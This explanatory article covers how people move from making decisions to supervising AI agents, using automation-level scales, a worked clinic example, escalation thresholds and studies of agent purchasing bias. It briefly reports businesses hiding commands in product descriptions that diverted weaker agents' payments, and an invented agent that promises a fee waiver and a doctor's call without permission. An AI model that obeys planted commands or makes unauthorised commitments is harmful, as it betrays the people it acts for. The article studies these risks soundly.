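# Delegating judgment to automated workflows: how people move from making decisions to supervising them

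## Deciding, approving and supervising: the basic distinctions

Delegating judgment to an automated workflow means letting software make decisions that a person used to make, such as which patient gets the last appointment of the day or whether a complaint should go to a manager. An automated workflow is a sequence of steps that software carries out without a person starting each one. Many workflows run on fixed rules, but others now run on an agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools such as a calendar or a mailbox. The people who used to make the decisions become supervisors who watch, approve, correct or stop the system, and often they still answer for the result.

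Fixed rules and agents differ in when the judgment happens. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An automated trading system follows strategies that analysts wrote beforehand, so the analysts made the judgments. An agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action only when a case arises, within the limits of its tools and permissions. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Workers have principals too; a nurse, for example, acts for the clinic that employs her.

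In an invented example, a clinic's agent books appointments, sends reminders and answers patients' messages. Of the 400 messages that arrive each day, four are urgent, such as a report of chest pain or a bad reaction to a new drug. The agent escalates 10 messages, meaning it passes them to a person, in this case a nurse, and handles the other 390 itself. Only two of the urgent messages are among the 10, so the nurse never sees the other two. Before the clinic had the agent, she read every message and judged which ones could not wait.

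### The four parts of a decision

At the clinic, the machine takes 390 messages and the nurse keeps 10, but the nurse's work may also change. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Engineers had long thought of automation roughly as a swap of machine for person. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people do better and what machines do better, as *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) recounts. Critics objected that such a list invites designers to look for places where a machine can replace a person.

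Their model splits a decision into four parts: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each part to a different degree. When a patient sends a message, gathering means reading it together with the patient's record, and analysing means estimating how urgent it is. Choosing means picking a reply, an appointment or a call to the patient, and acting means carrying out that choice.

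A cautious clinic might automate only the gathering, so that software brings up the record and the nurse does everything else. A bolder one might also automate the analysis, so that the agent sorts the messages by urgency and the nurse still reads all 400 in that order. In the example, the agent does all four parts for 390 messages. For the other 10, it gathers and analyses, and the nurse chooses and acts.

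Counting the nurse's 10 choices understates how much decision-making has moved to the agent, because the agent also decides, 400 times a day, whether a message should reach her. She still decides what to do about the messages she receives, but she cannot telephone a patient whose message she has not seen.

### Who must act, and what happens if nobody does

The usual vocabulary for degrees of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. Its ten-level scale runs from a person working unaided to a computer working alone. Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale from the act of choosing to the other parts of a decision. The table follows the version that Cummings prints, with a last column for the default, which is what happens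 when nobody makes an active choice.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Decides | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Must approve | No action |
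| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time | May veto | Action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards | Action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask | Action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own test says so | May never hear of it | Action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None | Action goes ahead |

Suppose the clinic wanted the nurse involved in every reply. At level 5, each draft would reach her with an approval prompt, a request that a person permit an action before the agent takes it. If she were at lunch, the patient would wait. At level 6, she would see the same draft and could still block it, but by default it would go out after, say, ten minutes. If she were at lunch, the patient would get a reply she hadn't read. At level 7, she would receive a copy of a reply already sent. She could write to the patient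 again, but she couldn't take back the first message.

The clinic currently operates at more than one level of automation. For the 390 messages, it operates at level 8 if the nurse can open a log of what the agent sent, and at level 9 if she hears only about the cases the agent selects. For the 10 escalated messages, she decides, so the level is near the bottom of the scale. A single number for the whole clinic would hide this difference. Cummings notes that the scale mainly concerns who has authority over the final decision, and covers much less about how a person and a computer work together. Nobody intended it as a rigid design rule either. It works well enough for distinguishing a person who decides from one who must approve, one who may veto and one who finds out afterwards.

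Researchers have since written new scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, sorts them by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads, and may have no means of taking over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or when an action falls into a risky class specified beforehand, and an observer can only watch.

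Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so these roles do not follow from how capable the agent is. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level of the scale, and only the user's involvement changes. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every step, while one that only does calculations can have a great deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody looking. If they are right, it took a choice by a developer or manager, and not just better software, to move the clinic's nurse out of 390 decisions a day. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, already uses the five roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy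 rises.

Approval means different things in the two scales. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent asks an "approver" only about exceptions, so hundreds of actions may go ahead without the person approving any of them. At level 5 of the older scale, the person approves every action. The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are even less precise. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant uses "in the loop" for agents whose transactions need a person's sign-off. He uses "on the loop" for agents that decide alone but can bring in a person for review, sometimes because another agent has flagged the case. In the same article, the analyst Fern Halper criticises organisations for using "human in the loop" without defining the person's role, so that it can mean someone who reasons about the work or someone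 who clicks a button.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

The nurse's job title and professional duties have not changed, and the clinic's rules may still say that she determines which patients need attention today. Organisational economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The nurse still has formal authority over all 400 messages, but the agent and whoever set its escalation rule have real authority over 390 of them.

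The formal level of automation does not guarantee that a person has real authority either. If the clinic moved to level 5 and the nurse approved every draft without reading it, she would have no control over the replies, even though none could go out without her approval.

Jobs like this existed before AI agents. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do" and attributed them to the previous fifteen years of automation. The description fits the clinic nurse's role in patient messages, though she may have plenty of other work.

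Automation researchers also name two ways supervision can go wrong. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. The nurse would show it if she opened an escalated message that the agent had marked "probably routine", saw in the record that the patient had just started a blood thinner, and still treated the message as routine. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. The nurse would be complacent if she went weeks without sampling the 390 handled messages, although 2 urgent ones are among them every day. Checking a very reliable system only rarely is not complacent when little is at stake.

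Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. When the nurse read every message, she might have noticed that five patients on the same new drug had mentioned dizziness in one week. An agent that sorts messages one by one may escalate none of these, because each might not be urgent on its own. The nurse would then miss the pattern without having made a mistake.

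Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply all three ideas to AI agents and add "approval fatigue", in which users who answer prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also object to scales built on the user's role. Calling someone an approver leaves out what the role demands, which is to judge each decision as an expert while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. The objection seems right, but the scales still have some use because they describe who may intervene and when. Whether a person with ordinary attention can do so is a separate, empirical question.

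### How widely agents are used at work

Figures on the spread of workplace agents come either from adoption surveys, which collect people's reports about their organisations, or from measurements of use, which count what agents did.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on McKinsey's survey, the broadest recent one, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The shares within any one function are much lower: 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. According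 to ITPro's report on the same survey, 47% of respondents' organisations are scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

Surveys that cover all kinds of AI give higher numbers, which are easy to misread as figures for agents. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll from the second quarter of 2026 in which 52% of US workers had used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily, most often for writing, editing or research. These uses can involve very little delegated judgment, as when a worker has a chatbot polish a letter. Companies' plans are an even weaker guide to how much judgment has been delegated. TechTarget cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them.

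Measured use looks narrower. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, analysed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic reports in a later analysis that on GitHub, a site where developers keep their code, the share of projects with signs of software-writing agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

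The sample also included tasks much like the clinic's. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy, and monitoring a mailbox and alerting staff to urgent business messages scored 7.5. Both scored 1.7 out of 10 for risk.

Anthropic acknowledges limits to these measurements. They cover one provider, Claude produced the classifications, and long coding jobs weigh heavily because they consist of many calls. A person may also review the work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe. The phrase "in the loop in some way" covers both a nurse who must approve a reply and one who can only interrupt. The low risk score for urgent-message alerts calls for particular caution because Anthropic rated the calls that agents made, and an alert that an agent wrongly fails to send leaves no call to rate.

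## What agents decide when they schedule, book, send messages and escalate

An instruction to an agent rarely covers everything it has to decide. "Fill Thursday's appointments" leaves open who gets the last one, and "book me a hotel near the conference" leaves open which hotel. The agent makes these choices itself, often without mentioning that there was a choice. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a study of supply chains, counts interpreting and prioritising information as one form of delegated authority. On that view, an agent that only sorts a nurse's messages has some authority over her work. How much these choices matter depends on what people see afterwards and how hard the result is to undo.

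### Scheduling

A scheduling agent receives a calendar, a set of requests and some rules about who is free when. It mainly decides whose request comes first. Suppose a clinic has one appointment left on Thursday and three patients who want it. The manager has told the agent to "make good use of the day".

| Patient | Days waiting | Urgency, out of 10 | Chance of turning up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 80% |
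| B | 2 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 5 | 4 | 98% |

If the agent serves whoever has waited longest, A gets the appointment. If it goes by urgency, B does, and if it tries to avoid an unused appointment, C does. Each is a fair reading of the manager's words. The agent could also combine the three columns in a formula, but its weights would determine who sees the doctor.

Some of these rules have unintended effects. Patients who work irregular shifts or have no car may miss more appointments, so an agent that ranks patients by their chance of turning up would repeatedly put them last, however ill they are. On a smaller scale, an agent that arranges office meetings by treating the director's calendar as fixed and everyone else's as movable ranks the director's time above everyone else's, even if it was only told to find a slot that suits everybody.

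Afterwards the manager sees that Thursday is full, but not the two patients who missed out or the rule that ranked them. Patient B sees only that the next free appointment is on Tuesday. Until Thursday, the staff can undo the choice with a couple of phone calls, although they would have to take back an appointment from someone who was counting on it. After that, they can only offer a later one. A single appointment is usually a small matter, but the agent applies its rule every day, and the manager has no reason to look into it when the diary is full.

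### Booking

A booking agent receives a request with a few conditions, such as a city, a date and a maximum price. Several offers usually meet them, so the agent books one or shortlists a few for the user. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 such choices, built from 179 real hotels in New York City. In one, the options were a three-star hotel at $148 a night with a guest score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper room, while Gemma3 4B and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Both choices were acceptable because the request didn't specify how much extra the user would pay for comfort. Across all the two-option tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

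Kireyev estimated how much weight each model put on price, guest score and other features, then calculated the dollar value each placed on one extra point of guest score for a $250 room. It was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. A company that switched to the smallest model to save on computing could therefore end up with an agent that books more expensive rooms. Published estimates for human guests run from about zero to $61 per point, below every model whose preferences Kireyev could estimate well, but those studies measured somewhat different things, and no people did the same tasks as the models. The dollar values also depended heavily on the prompt, though the ranking of the models changed less. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason in writing before it answered, its figure fell from $1,020 to $147.

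#### The order of the options

A hotel's position on a list can affect whether an agent books it, even though being first doesn't make the hotel any better. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person. Because the changes were random, they must have caused any differences in what the models bought.

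All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the same product an estimated 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain text list also made little difference, so the cause is not just how the models read a screen.

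The size of the effect varies widely between models. Five small models among the 28 that Kireyev tested chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were like. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), 12 models chose among five made-up hotels. The top position was worth about $12 a night on average, although for one model the advantage was roughly ten times the usual size. For some models the effect reverses. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents compared two product pages in a web shop. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to buy a product if it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely.

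The order in which offers arrive may affect an agent's choice more than the order of search results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, developed at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. When three identical businesses differed only in their place in the search results, the strongest models chose among them almost evenly. But every model favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time.

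Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but not all their results fall in that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. That is still a large advantage for something unrelated to price or quality. Accepting the first adequate offer can be sensible when waiting has serious drawbacks, but these agents had instructions to find the lowest-priced offer that met every requirement.

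When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the extra results led agents to talk to unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

People have habits of this kind too, and the evidence conflicts on whether theirs are stronger than those of agents. Cherep and colleagues gave 30 people the same product pairs as 17 models. Seeing a product first shifted the people's choices by 4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample that small. Averaged across order, price, ratings and sales cues, the people reacted less than any of the models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports the opposite for position, with a stronger bias in people than in most models. The evidence therefore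 doesn't show that agents in general are more easily swayed by order than the people they replace. A better-supported concern is that many people may use the same agent, which would make their purchases less varied because its habits would replace their different ones. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models, and some brands of stapler never sold.

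#### What sellers can do

Sellers can write their own product descriptions, and some phrases lead a model to accept a higher price. To measure this effect, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item. "Recommended by audio experts" offset 19.8%, while "Only a few left in stock" offset just 1.6%. The effect varied by model, and with Claude Sonnet the best-seller sentence offset only 1.8%.

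For the user, this amounts to a hidden surcharge. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since a product that many people buy may well be better, and Buecheler and colleagues do not call the whole effect irrational. But the agent in their experiment had no way to check the claim. Businesses can also manipulate agents outright. In the Microsoft simulation, some hid commands to customers' agents in their descriptions. Bansal and colleagues found that this often diverted every payment made by weaker models such as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely.

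#### What the user sees and can undo

The user typically sees one booking, or a short list, with a sentence or two of explanation, which is some help. Baig and colleagues compared the ranking of reasons in models' explanations with the ranking of features that actually affected their choices. The two agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the explanations did not mention that list position also affected the choices, so even a careful reader would miss that effect.

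Even when the user makes the final choice from a list, the way an agent describes the options can affect that choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chat agent that displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the agent to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of those people reported noticing any bias. A "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand made no statistically significant difference to the share who chose a sponsored book. The agent was working for the seller, so the experiment doesn't predict what an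 agent working for the user would do. But it does suggest that leaving the final choice to the user is a weak safeguard when the same agent selects and describes the options.

A refundable room is easy to cancel, but cancelling other bookings can mean losing the whole fare. Knowing that there is a reason to cancel is harder, because the better room may never have appeared on the user's screen. Users can leave less for the agent to decide by stating what they want, though agents may overreact. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user was "on a tight budget", the agents chose mainly on price and largely disregarded other features, so a traveller who mentions money in passing might get the cheapest room in town.

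All these experiments used simplified shops or simulated markets, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures will soon be out of date. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row of the mock shop to the top row. An organisation that delegates its purchases would have to test the model it uses, and again after each update.

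### Sending messages

An agent that handles messages receives the incoming mail, some earlier correspondence and an account from which it can send. It chooses whether to answer, whom to write to, which facts to state and what to promise. Suppose a clinic patient asks whether she can cancel tomorrow's appointment, and the agent's instruction is to be helpful and keep patients happy. It replies, "Of course, and there's no charge. Dr Lee will call you this afternoon to rearrange." The reply sounds friendly and routine, but the agent has waived a late fee and committed Dr Lee to a call. At most clinics, a receptionist would have asked somebody before doing either.

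The patient has no reason to treat this promise differently from one made by the receptionist, because it comes from the clinic's address and in the clinic's name. The clinic may have to honour it, as Air Canada did after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. Organisations that let agents talk to customers therefore have to decide which statements the agents may make. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing based on interviews with executives at nine companies, describes how the telephone company One NZ did so. Agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in One NZ's app. Its leaders decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use that constraint to decide which customer interactions to automate and which need a person.

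Choosing whom to contact is less noticeable but can matter as much. In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better, so contacting fewer isn't always a fault. Still, a manager who asks an agent to get quotes from local builders will see the quotes and may never think about the builders the agent didn't ask.

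The person supervising the agent can usually check what it sent. But by the time she sends a correction, a patient may have stayed at home to wait for a call, or taken a second tablet because the agent said it was fine. The harm depends on what the recipient does before the correction arrives, so an error about a dose can do far more harm than an error about opening hours, even if the agent states both with the same confidence.

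An agent with access to a mailbox can often archive and delete messages. Archiving is harmless, and a deleted message may stay in the bin for some weeks, but permanent deletion can't be undone unless somebody kept a copy. A user may tell the agent to ask before it deletes anything, but if she has also given it permission to delete, her mail is safe only as long as the agent follows that instruction. Without that permission, the agent couldn't delete messages even if it misread her instruction or lost track of it during a long job.

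### Escalating

The clinic's nurse can correct a bad reply or move an appointment only if the problem reaches her. The agent receives all 400 messages a day and works from an instruction such as "pass on anything urgent". It has to decide what counts as urgent, how likely each message is to be urgent, and how likely that must be before it passes the message on. It also writes the summary that goes with each escalated message. If a patient writes of "a tight feeling across my chest" and the agent summarizes this as "mild discomfort", the nurse receives the case but may leave it until after lunch.

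MIT CISR suggests sorting decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning how damaging and how hard to reverse a mistake would be. Software can handle decisions that are low on both, and people should lead on those that are high on both. A question about opening hours is low on both, and "I've felt strange since I started the new tablets" is high on both. When the answer is clear but a mistake would be damaging, the agent acts within set limits and people deal with the exceptions. The scheme is a sensible starting point, but it is based on interviews, not on a comparison of companies that did and didn't use it. It also doesn't tell the clinic exactly which messages the agent can handle and which need a person.

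#### Working out a threshold

A short calculation can supply that line. Let p be the chance that a message is urgent, L the loss if the clinic mishandles an urgent message, and c the cost of having the nurse look. If the agent escalates the message, the clinic pays c whether or not the message turns out to be urgent. If the agent handles the message itself, the clinic loses L with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is p × L. Escalating is therefore the cheaper course when

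p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs $5 of the nurse's time to look at a message and that the agent estimates a 2% chance that the message is urgent. The table shows the calculation for two values of L.

| Loss if mishandled (L) | Threshold (c / L) | Expected loss if the agent keeps it | Cost of a look | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5% | $20 | $5 | The nurse |
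| $100 | 5% | $2 | $5 | The agent |

The calculation assumes that the nurse recognises every urgent message, the agent mishandles every urgent message it keeps, and both handle the rest equally well. If the nurse catches only 80% of the urgent messages she reads, a look prevents less harm, and with L at $1,000 the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.625%. If instead the agent deals adequately with half of the urgent messages it keeps, perhaps by telling the patient to ring for an ambulance, the threshold rises to 1%. The cost of a look, which the calculation treats as fixed, grows when the nurse already has more cases than she can handle.

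L should also account for time. The agent's decision to hold back a message is in one sense easy to reverse, because the nurse can still act on the message if she comes across it later. But an eight-hour delay that may do no harm when the message is about a repeat prescription may cause most of the harm when it is about chest pain.

#### The value judgment in the threshold

The message, the agent's estimate and the nurse's time are the same in both rows of the table. Only the figure somebody put on the harm differs, and it determines whether the nurse sees the message. The clinic might arrive at $100 if it counts only the consequences for itself, such as an apology and a refunded fee, but even $1,000 looks low if it counts a patient's night in hospital.

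The threshold also implies how many messages the clinic is willing to have the nurse open to find one that is urgent. At 0.5% the limit is 200, and at 5% it is 20. More data about patients' messages would improve the estimate of p, but wouldn't settle whether 200 is too many. That depends on how much the clinic thinks it owes its patients and what else the nurse could do with her time.

The clinic's manager may never have chosen this threshold. It may have come with the software, or be implied by an instruction that nobody thought of as setting a number. Suppose a developer writes "escalate only if the message is probably urgent", and the agent takes "probably" to mean a chance above 50%. If having someone look at a message costs $5, that threshold is right only if mishandling an urgent message costs $10. The developer surely didn't believe the cost was that low, and wrote "probably" just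 because it sounded reasonable.

One NZ's rule that a wrong price is never acceptable goes to the other extreme. Taken literally, it makes L in effect unlimited, so a person would have to check every reply that had any chance of misstating a price. A company can avoid this by not letting the agent write prices at all, for instance by having ordinary software insert them from the official list. MIT CISR reports that One NZ relies on limits built into its systems and tests new agents on small groups of customers first. Such a test makes sense only if some errors might still get through, so the company presumably accepts a very small risk in practice.

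#### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. Of the messages it gives a 2% chance of being urgent, for example, about 2 in 100 should turn out to be urgent. An agent can rank messages in the right order and still be poorly calibrated. If all its estimates are too low, for instance, the clinic's cutoff will be in the wrong place.

Suppose an agent receives 100 messages of a kind that is urgent 2% of the time, but estimates the chance at 0.3%. With L at $1,000 and the threshold at 0.5%, it keeps them all. Two are urgent, so the clinic loses $2,000, while having the nurse read all 100 would have cost $500. The agent followed the rule, and inspecting the rule would not reveal the error in the agent's estimate.

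Small thresholds make such errors hard to find. To tell whether a class of messages belongs above or below 0.5%, the clinic may have to distinguish, for example, a true rate of 0.4% from one of 0.6%. Among 1,000 messages, that is a difference between about four urgent ones and six, which could easily be due to chance. Among 10,000, it is about 40 against 60, which is much clearer, but someone would have to check whether each of the 10,000 had been urgent. The threshold should be lower when a missed case would do more harm, and checking the agent's estimates near a lower threshold takes more data.

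An agent's estimates may also change with how a case is presented. In the purchasing experiments, the same facts led to different choices when they appeared in another order or format. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. They found that a best-seller claim could offset a price increase of 2.0%, but 10.8% when they passed Jev the same product details as structured data. This is only a hint, because choosing headphones is very different from judging symptoms. Still, if a change of format moved a 2% estimate to 0.4%, the patient's message would not reach the nurse.

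How well the agent can tell urgent messages from routine ones also matters. Four of the clinic's 400 daily messages are urgent, so an agent with no idea which four could give every message a 1% chance of being urgent. It would escalate all 400 with L at $1,000 and none with L at $100. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but useless to the nurse, who would read either every message, as she did before, or none.

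#### The cases nobody sees

The nurse can tell from reading the day's 10 escalated messages that eight didn't need her. She would have to search the 390 messages the agent didn't escalate to discover that it had missed two urgent ones.

A manager who knew the true numbers could check whether the agent keeps too many messages. Having the nurse read the other 390 would cost $1,950 a day. That would avert $2,000 of harm if L is $1,000, which makes it just worthwhile, but only $200 if L is $100. This calculation depends on the number of missed cases, which the example supplies but nobody at a real clinic would have. The clinic learns of some missed cases when a patient complains or turns up at a hospital. It never learns of others, because the patient recovers, goes to another doctor, or doesn't connect what happened with a message sent a week earlier. In the clinic's records, these cases look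 the same as messages that the agent handled well.

Feedback from the nurse can make matters worse. If she complains about eight needless interruptions a day, the manager may raise the threshold for escalation. Suppose the agent now escalates four messages a day, one of them urgent. The nurse has six fewer to read, and the share that deserve her attention has risen from 20% to 25%. Everyone at the clinic can see this improvement, but the number of urgent messages she never sees has risen from two a day to three. Unless someone opens a random sample of the messages the agent didn't escalate, the clinic may consider the change a success.

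## Why the right to decide can come apart from control of the decision

A manager can keep the right to approve everything an agent does and still have little say in what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how this happens with human subordinates. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that the executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information.

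In their model, a worker looks for a project on behalf of a principal. The candidates all look alike at first, and some would do so much damage that neither would pick one at random. The worker investigates and may learn what each project would bring. The principal can also investigate, but this takes time. If she succeeds, she picks the project that suits her best, whatever the worker has proposed. If she fails, her best choice is to accept his proposal, provided their interests overlap enough that it is better on average than doing nothing. In that case, the worker has real authority, although she could still overrule him.

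Suppose, with invented figures, that the principal's investigation succeeds 25% of the time and the worker's 80% of the time. She gets her own preferred project in 25% of cases. In 60% (0.75 × 0.80), her investigation fails and his succeeds, so she approves his choice. In the remaining 15%, both investigations fail and no project goes ahead. If she becomes so busy that her success rate falls to 5%, she approves his choice in 76% of cases (0.95 × 0.80), even though her formal powers haven't changed.

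A wide span of control can cause this kind of overload, because each additional subordinate makes it harder for the principal to investigate any one proposal. Urgency also reduces checking. In Aghion and Tirole's version of the model for urgent decisions, the principal can start to investigate only when the proposal arrives, and she loses a day of the project's profit for each day she spends investigating. The sooner the opportunity will pass, the less she checks, and if she trusts the worker enough, she doesn't check at all. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then usually have to approve it.

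A principal who is too busy to interfere loses control, but her workers put more effort into investigating because they are less likely to be overruled. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a firm does best to give its managers more subordinates than would be worthwhile if workers' effort did not depend on how busy their managers were.

### Signing off an agent's proposals

In another invented example, the clinic's manager has to approve every supply order that an agent proposes. The agent has read the stock records, the price lists and the delivery terms. The manager sees one line, "40 boxes of gloves, $312", and a button. She could check the price list for each order if there were five a day, but not if there were 80. If the gloves will run out tomorrow, even a short delay may do more harm than a poor price. She approves the orders because she has no better information, so the agent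 has real authority over them.

The benefit that Aghion and Tirole found in overload mostly disappears when a software agent makes the proposals. A human buyer might search harder for a good supplier if he knew his choice would stand, but an agent will usually search the same way whether or not the manager reads its proposals. The clinic therefore loses control without gaining initiative.

The manager can still use her right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal who knows nothing about the projects can withhold her signature until the worker shows her evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify herself, such as a link to the supplier's own price list rather than the agent's claim that "this is the best price available."

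She could also let the agent order first and step in afterwards, but then she would correct only the larger mistakes. If returning a delivery costs $30, she will let a $20 overpayment stand even if she notices it. She also cannot judge her influence by how often she rejects orders. A month without rejections might mean the agent buys well or she has stopped checking. With human subordinates, it might also mean that they no longer propose what they expect her to refuse, which Aghion and Tirole call self-censorship.

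### Choosing from the agent's menu

As with the hotel rooms and the builders' quotes, an agent that offers the manager several suppliers may leave out the best one, perhaps because that supplier doesn't take orders online. She may still feel more in control because she picks from the list herself.

Checking the menu more carefully wouldn't show the manager anything the agent left out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority chooses which findings to report, so everything it reports can be true and verifiable while the best option is missing. To find that option, she would have to search for suppliers herself, which is the work she gave to the agent.

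The limits on what an agent proposes may come from outside the organisation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a vendor has already limited what its system will recommend, and that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gave versions of GPT, Claude and Llama 20 decisions with two options each, then varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation changed. Llama was much less able to change its recommendation after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty, than before it, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed whose interests the model put first.

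Some of this rigidity is deliberate, and few managers would want an agent that recommends something dangerous whenever business is bad. The evidence on commercial models is indirect, because Park could not compare them with versions from before their training. Still, a manager who chooses among the options an agent offers may be sharing real authority with a vendor whose priorities she doesn't know and can't renegotiate.

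### How an AI affects the worker's effort

In many workplaces a worker and an AI both look for the answer, and the organisation has to decide whose choice is final. Athey, Bryan and Gans adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this situation in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), giving the principal an AI that investigates on her behalf. They ask who should have the final decision, and whether a better AI always leaves the principal better off.

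The principal's favourite project gives her B and the worker βb. The worker's favourite gives him b and the principal αB. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how well each side's favourite serves the other. A hiring manager who prefers applicants like himself, for example, has an α below 1. Doing nothing gives both sides zero, and choosing a project blindly would be worse.

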